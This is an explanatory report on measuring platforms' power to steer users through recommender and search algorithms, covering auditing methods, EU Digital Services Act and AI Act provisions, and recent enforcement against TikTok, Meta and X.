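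If a law banned rule A, the service's power would fall to 5 minutes, even if it had never intended to use that rule. P describes what a platform could do, and a powerful platform may be using none of its power. Hardt and colleagues see a high P as a reason to investigate, and they distinguish power from harm. A service that could get many people to take up running might score as high as one that could get them to gamble.

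The measure also gives an upper bound on how much a platform can gain by steering. A firm can improve its predictions by learning how people behave now, or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that steering can improve on learning by at most 4LP, where L is the greatest rate at which the firm's loss changes with the data. With L = 1 and P = 0.02, the gain is at most 0.08. A firm with no power has no reason to steer, so there would also be no incentive to steer for reinforcement learning to discover.

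In one model of a market, a monopolist that can personalise its decisions has the most power, because it can push each person as far as that person will go. Alternatives to the service reduce this power, and two competing firms with interchangeable services can end up with none. Social networks are far from interchangeable, since a user's friends may all be on one of them. Firms that lack this power individually can also regain it by colluding.

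### Estimating power from outside the company

Researchers cannot test every rule a platform might adopt, but they can test one, and its average effect gives a lower bound on P. This bound can be much too low. In the example, comparing average viewing would give a bound of 5 minutes from rule B and zero from rule A, although P is 16.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, applied the idea to online search. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results before the user saw them, without the search engine's involvement. The extension recorded the position of each click but no search terms. Between September 2023 and January 2024 they collected 45,625 usable clicks from 85 people, nearly all on Google.

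The first result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, its share fell to 24 per cent, a loss of 44 per cent. Swapping it with the third reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with a box of shopping offers, a one-place demotion, combined with the box and advertisements, cut the first result's clicks by 66 per cent. This figure is less certain because these pages made up only 3.2 per cent of the data. The sample was also limited to people the researchers had approached personally, although the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place demotion in Britain.

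The Commission's figure came from the case in which it fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, shows how an investigator could turn the experiment into evidence for such a case. Suppose that 80 per cent of a rival's search traffic comes from Google, and that 70 per cent of those visits occur when the rival is in the top two results. If demotion reduces a site's clicks by 0.8 × 66 per cent on average, Google can influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 per cent, of that traffic. A platform therefore needs both a large share of a rival's traffic and a strong effect on each visitor to have much power over that rival.

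Power over opinions is harder to estimate. If searches are independent, about 90 searches under each arrangement give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 43 to 24 per cent, but the same chance of detecting a shift in opinion of 0.02 standard deviations requires about 39,000 people in each group. Gauthier and colleagues measured a larger effect in an experiment on X, where switching on the algorithm moved political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations. That shift can serve as an estimated lower bound on X's power over users who had preferred the chronological feed.

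Extending that bound to a whole population requires assuming that users do not influence one another, which is reasonable for clicks on search results but not for opinions.

### Auditing a feed against a baseline

An auditor can avoid measuring opinions by comparing feeds instead. Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, consider rules of the form "the algorithm should behave similarly for these two users", where the two might be identical except for their politics. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, replace the second user with a baseline feed, such as posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The audit has four steps:

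1. The auditor invents a user and has the platform produce both a filtered feed and a baseline feed for that user.

2. A statistical model summarises each feed in a few numbers, such as the average position of its posts on an issue.

3. The auditor measures the gap between the two summaries, giving more weight to differences that the feeds reveal clearly.

4. The platform fails if the gap is larger than chance would plausibly produce, for any of the invented users.

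The auditor doesn't need the algorithm's code or any real person's data. The idea is that if even a very attentive and impressionable reader could not tell that the two feeds came from different sources, no reader's decisions should differ much between them.

Suppose that each feed has 50 posts, whose positions on an issue have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. For a single invented user and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the platform fails if the averages of the two feeds differ by more than

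$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{2\times3.84}{50}}\approx0.20 .$$

This test is poor at finding a small slant in everyone's feed. If the auditor checks 1,000 users and wants an overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the permitted gap for each user rises to about 0.41. A platform that slanted every feed by 0.05 would then have about a 17 per cent chance of failing the test. Pooling the same 1,000 feeds would reduce the standard error to about 0.003 and make the slant easy to detect. An auditor looking for a population-wide shift should therefore test the average gap as well as individual feeds.

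Cen and Shah measure the burden of an audit by the reward the platform loses when it may show only feeds that pass. They prove that this loss can be zero if the reward does not depend on some property of the feed that the platform can vary freely. For example, if engagement depended only on the average position of posts, the platform could keep that average and add variety until the feed passed. On a real platform, variety almost certainly affects engagement too, so the loss is unlikely to be zero.

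The same result shows one way to game the audit. In the example, raising the standard deviation of posts from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the permitted gap from 0.10 to 0.20. Cen and Shah welcome the incentive to offer more diverse content, but a platform could use the larger gap to slant its feeds further. The later version makes this harder by judging the gap against the variety in each feed separately, so making only the filtered feed more varied no longer helps. However, the platform supplies the baseline algorithm, so it could make the baseline more varied too.

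A platform could also recognise the invented users and treat them differently from real ones. Cen and colleagues note that a platform can run the test itself beforehand, which helps an honest company comply but lets a dishonest one tune its algorithm to known test cases. Auditors could keep the test users secret and compare the results with feeds that volunteers record in their browsers. A browser extension like the one Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used is harder to game because it runs experiments on real searches.

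The choice of baseline is a weakness here, as it was with safe shifts. If a user follows accounts that spread conspiracy theories, the chronological feed will show their posts, and Cen and colleagues accept that their audit would not flag this. The baseline may also contain the effects of earlier steering, such as posts from accounts that X's algorithm led people to follow.

Performative power is less sensitive to the starting point. If the set of allowed rules stays the same, measuring from a different rule in that set can at most double or halve it. In the ten-user example, P is 16 minutes if the service starts from the current rule and 17 from either of the others. P depends much more on which rules the regulator includes in the set.

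### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, with its strictest duties reserved for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI outright, including some forms of manipulation. These are the provisions most relevant to recommenders:

| Provision | What it requires or prohibits | Key wording |
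|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Platforms must explain how they rank content and which settings users can change | "the main parameters used in their recommender systems" |
| Article 34 | Very large platforms must assess systemic risks at least once a year | "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" |
| Article 35 | They must mitigate those risks | "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" |
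| Article 38 | They must offer an alternative for each recommender | "not based on profiling" |
| Article 40 | They must give vetted researchers access to data | "detection, identification and understanding of systemic risks" |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Nobody may market or use AI with certain manipulative techniques | "materially distorting the behaviour of a person or a group of persons" |

Article 27 requires platforms to explain how they rank posts, but not how the ranking affects users. A platform can comply by stating that it ranks posts by predicted interest, even if it doesn't know whether this changes anyone's opinion.

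Article 34 is much closer to what the mean-field models describe. It requires platforms to consider the severity and probability of each risk, including how their recommenders contribute to it, but sets no minimum effect per person. A shift like the one measured on X, which can change about 5 per cent of people's answers, would affect half a million people in an electorate of 10 million. If a platform's own tests revealed a shift of this size before an election, the platform would struggle to argue that it had no risk to assess.

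The effect must still be negative, and the Act does not say when a change in political opinion counts as negative. A campaign of accurate voting information could also shift opinion. Article 35 also does not require a platform to eliminate every shift. A small shift across a whole population can therefore trigger the duties to assess and mitigate without itself being illegal, but the platform breaks the law if it neglects those duties.

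The AI Act's ban is much narrower. It covers techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The technique must also distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause "significant harm".

A small shift from an ordinary ranking algorithm would probably not meet this test. The half million people in the example changed their answers, but each had read genuine posts, and it would be hard to show that the order of those posts appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide. The phrase "a group of persons" lets a regulator consider more than one person at a time, and the ban covers effects as well as objectives, but the technique itself must still qualify. The word "purposefully" poorly describes a recommender that learned,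 without anyone intending it, to change users because this raised later engagement. A chatbot whose operator instructed it to deceive voters would be a much clearer case.

The AI Act's rules on manipulation depend on how the influence works and what harm follows, while the Digital Services Act covers the risks a service creates and what its operator has done about them. Neither law treats all steering towards a target as manipulation.

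### Enforcement so far

The Commission has begun to apply the Digital Services Act to recommenders, mostly because of their effects on wellbeing. In February 2024 it opened proceedings against TikTok that cover, among other issues, what PPC Land's *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case* calls the recommender's "rabbit hole effect". In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender, breached the Act. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission found TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users.

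The remedies suggested at this preliminary stage include screen-time breaks, disabling infinite scroll over time and adapting the recommender. The European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026) explains that the platform can examine the files and reply in writing before any final decision. A final decision can bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of global annual turnover and an order to take corrective measures.

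On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Meta. It listed the highly personalised recommenders of Instagram and Facebook among the features that may harm users' physical and mental wellbeing (Slaughter and May, *Meta joins TikTok in the Commission's crosshairs over addictive design*, 2026).

The investigation of X is more closely related to steering opinion. In January 2026, the European Commission extended the proceedings it had opened in December 2023 to cover X's management of risks from its recommenders (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that this includes X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, an AI model made by X's sister company. The duty to manage risks covers all the systemic risks defined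 in the Digital Services Act, so the inquiry could consider elections as well as illegal content.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. It objected to the misleading design of X's blue checkmark, a lack of transparency about advertising and, as European Interest's *Digital Services Act* reports, X's failure to give researchers access to public data. The fine was not for X's recommender, but the failure to provide access is relevant because outsiders cannot estimate a platform's influence without data.

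The Commission can also find a platform in breach for failing to assess and mitigate risks. It has done so with the online marketplace AliExpress, which has until 20 October 2026 to submit an action plan, according to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*. The case concerned illegal products, and the Commission could point to specific failures, such as product checks that sellers could easily get round. A case about opinions would need an equally concrete measure. An estimate of performative power could show that a platform's influence was large enough to assess, but the Commission would still have to argue that it was harmful.

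### Free expression and control by the state

Selecting and ordering posts can be a form of expression, and a law against "harmful" ranking could lead platforms to hide lawful posts to be safe. Cen and colleagues argue that in the United States, a user-driven baseline avoids this problem because the government does not decide which content is good. If an author loses readers, it is because users chose not to follow that author.

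In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but did not decide whether the same holds for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A legal duty to keep rankings close to a baseline could restrict that expression even if the duty is neutral between opinions. Requiring disclosure and access for researchers restricts a platform much less, because it can still rank posts as it likes.

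A state that can demand changes to a recommender could also use this power to favour its own supporters. The US government has criticised the European rules as censorship. In response to the charge that the rules are undemocratic, EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that EU legislation needs the support of elected governments and elected members of the European Parliament, and that the member states supported the Act unanimously. This is a good defence of how the law was made, but elected governments can also abuse a power over ranking.

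Measures that ignore the direction of a shift offer better protection against bias by the regulator. Performative power is the same whether a platform could move people left or right, so a regulator can estimate it without deciding which opinions are correct or, as a polarisation penalty requires, which are neutral. Publishing the evidence would also help, because outsiders cannot check a decision for bias if they cannot read it. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the Commission did not publish its decision against X, which became public only when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

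### If few people choose the other feed

Article 38 lets users opt out of profiling, but it protects only those who do. If a recommender shifts its users by 0.12 standard deviations and 5 per cent of them opt out, the average shift across the population falls only to 0.114, assuming that users do not influence one another. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment were already using the chronological feed, but they were active users in a paid study, so uptake among the general public could be much lower.

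Users can also leave too late to undo a platform's influence, as the lasting effect of X's algorithm suggests. A feed without profiling can still steer users, since a platform can show everyone the same slanted post without using personal data.

If the feed without profiling were the default, it would reach many more people, because most would probably leave the setting alone. This would have drawbacks for both the platform and its users, since chronological feeds in the 2020 experiments reduced time on Facebook and Instagram and showed people more untrustworthy content. Other feeds without profiling might do better, as Article 38 does not require chronological order.

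The option is useful even if hardly anyone chooses it. To offer it, each very large platform must maintain a working alternative, which auditors could use as a baseline. Randomly assigning some consenting new users to it would also give researchers a comparison group whose choice of accounts the usual recommender had not yet changed.
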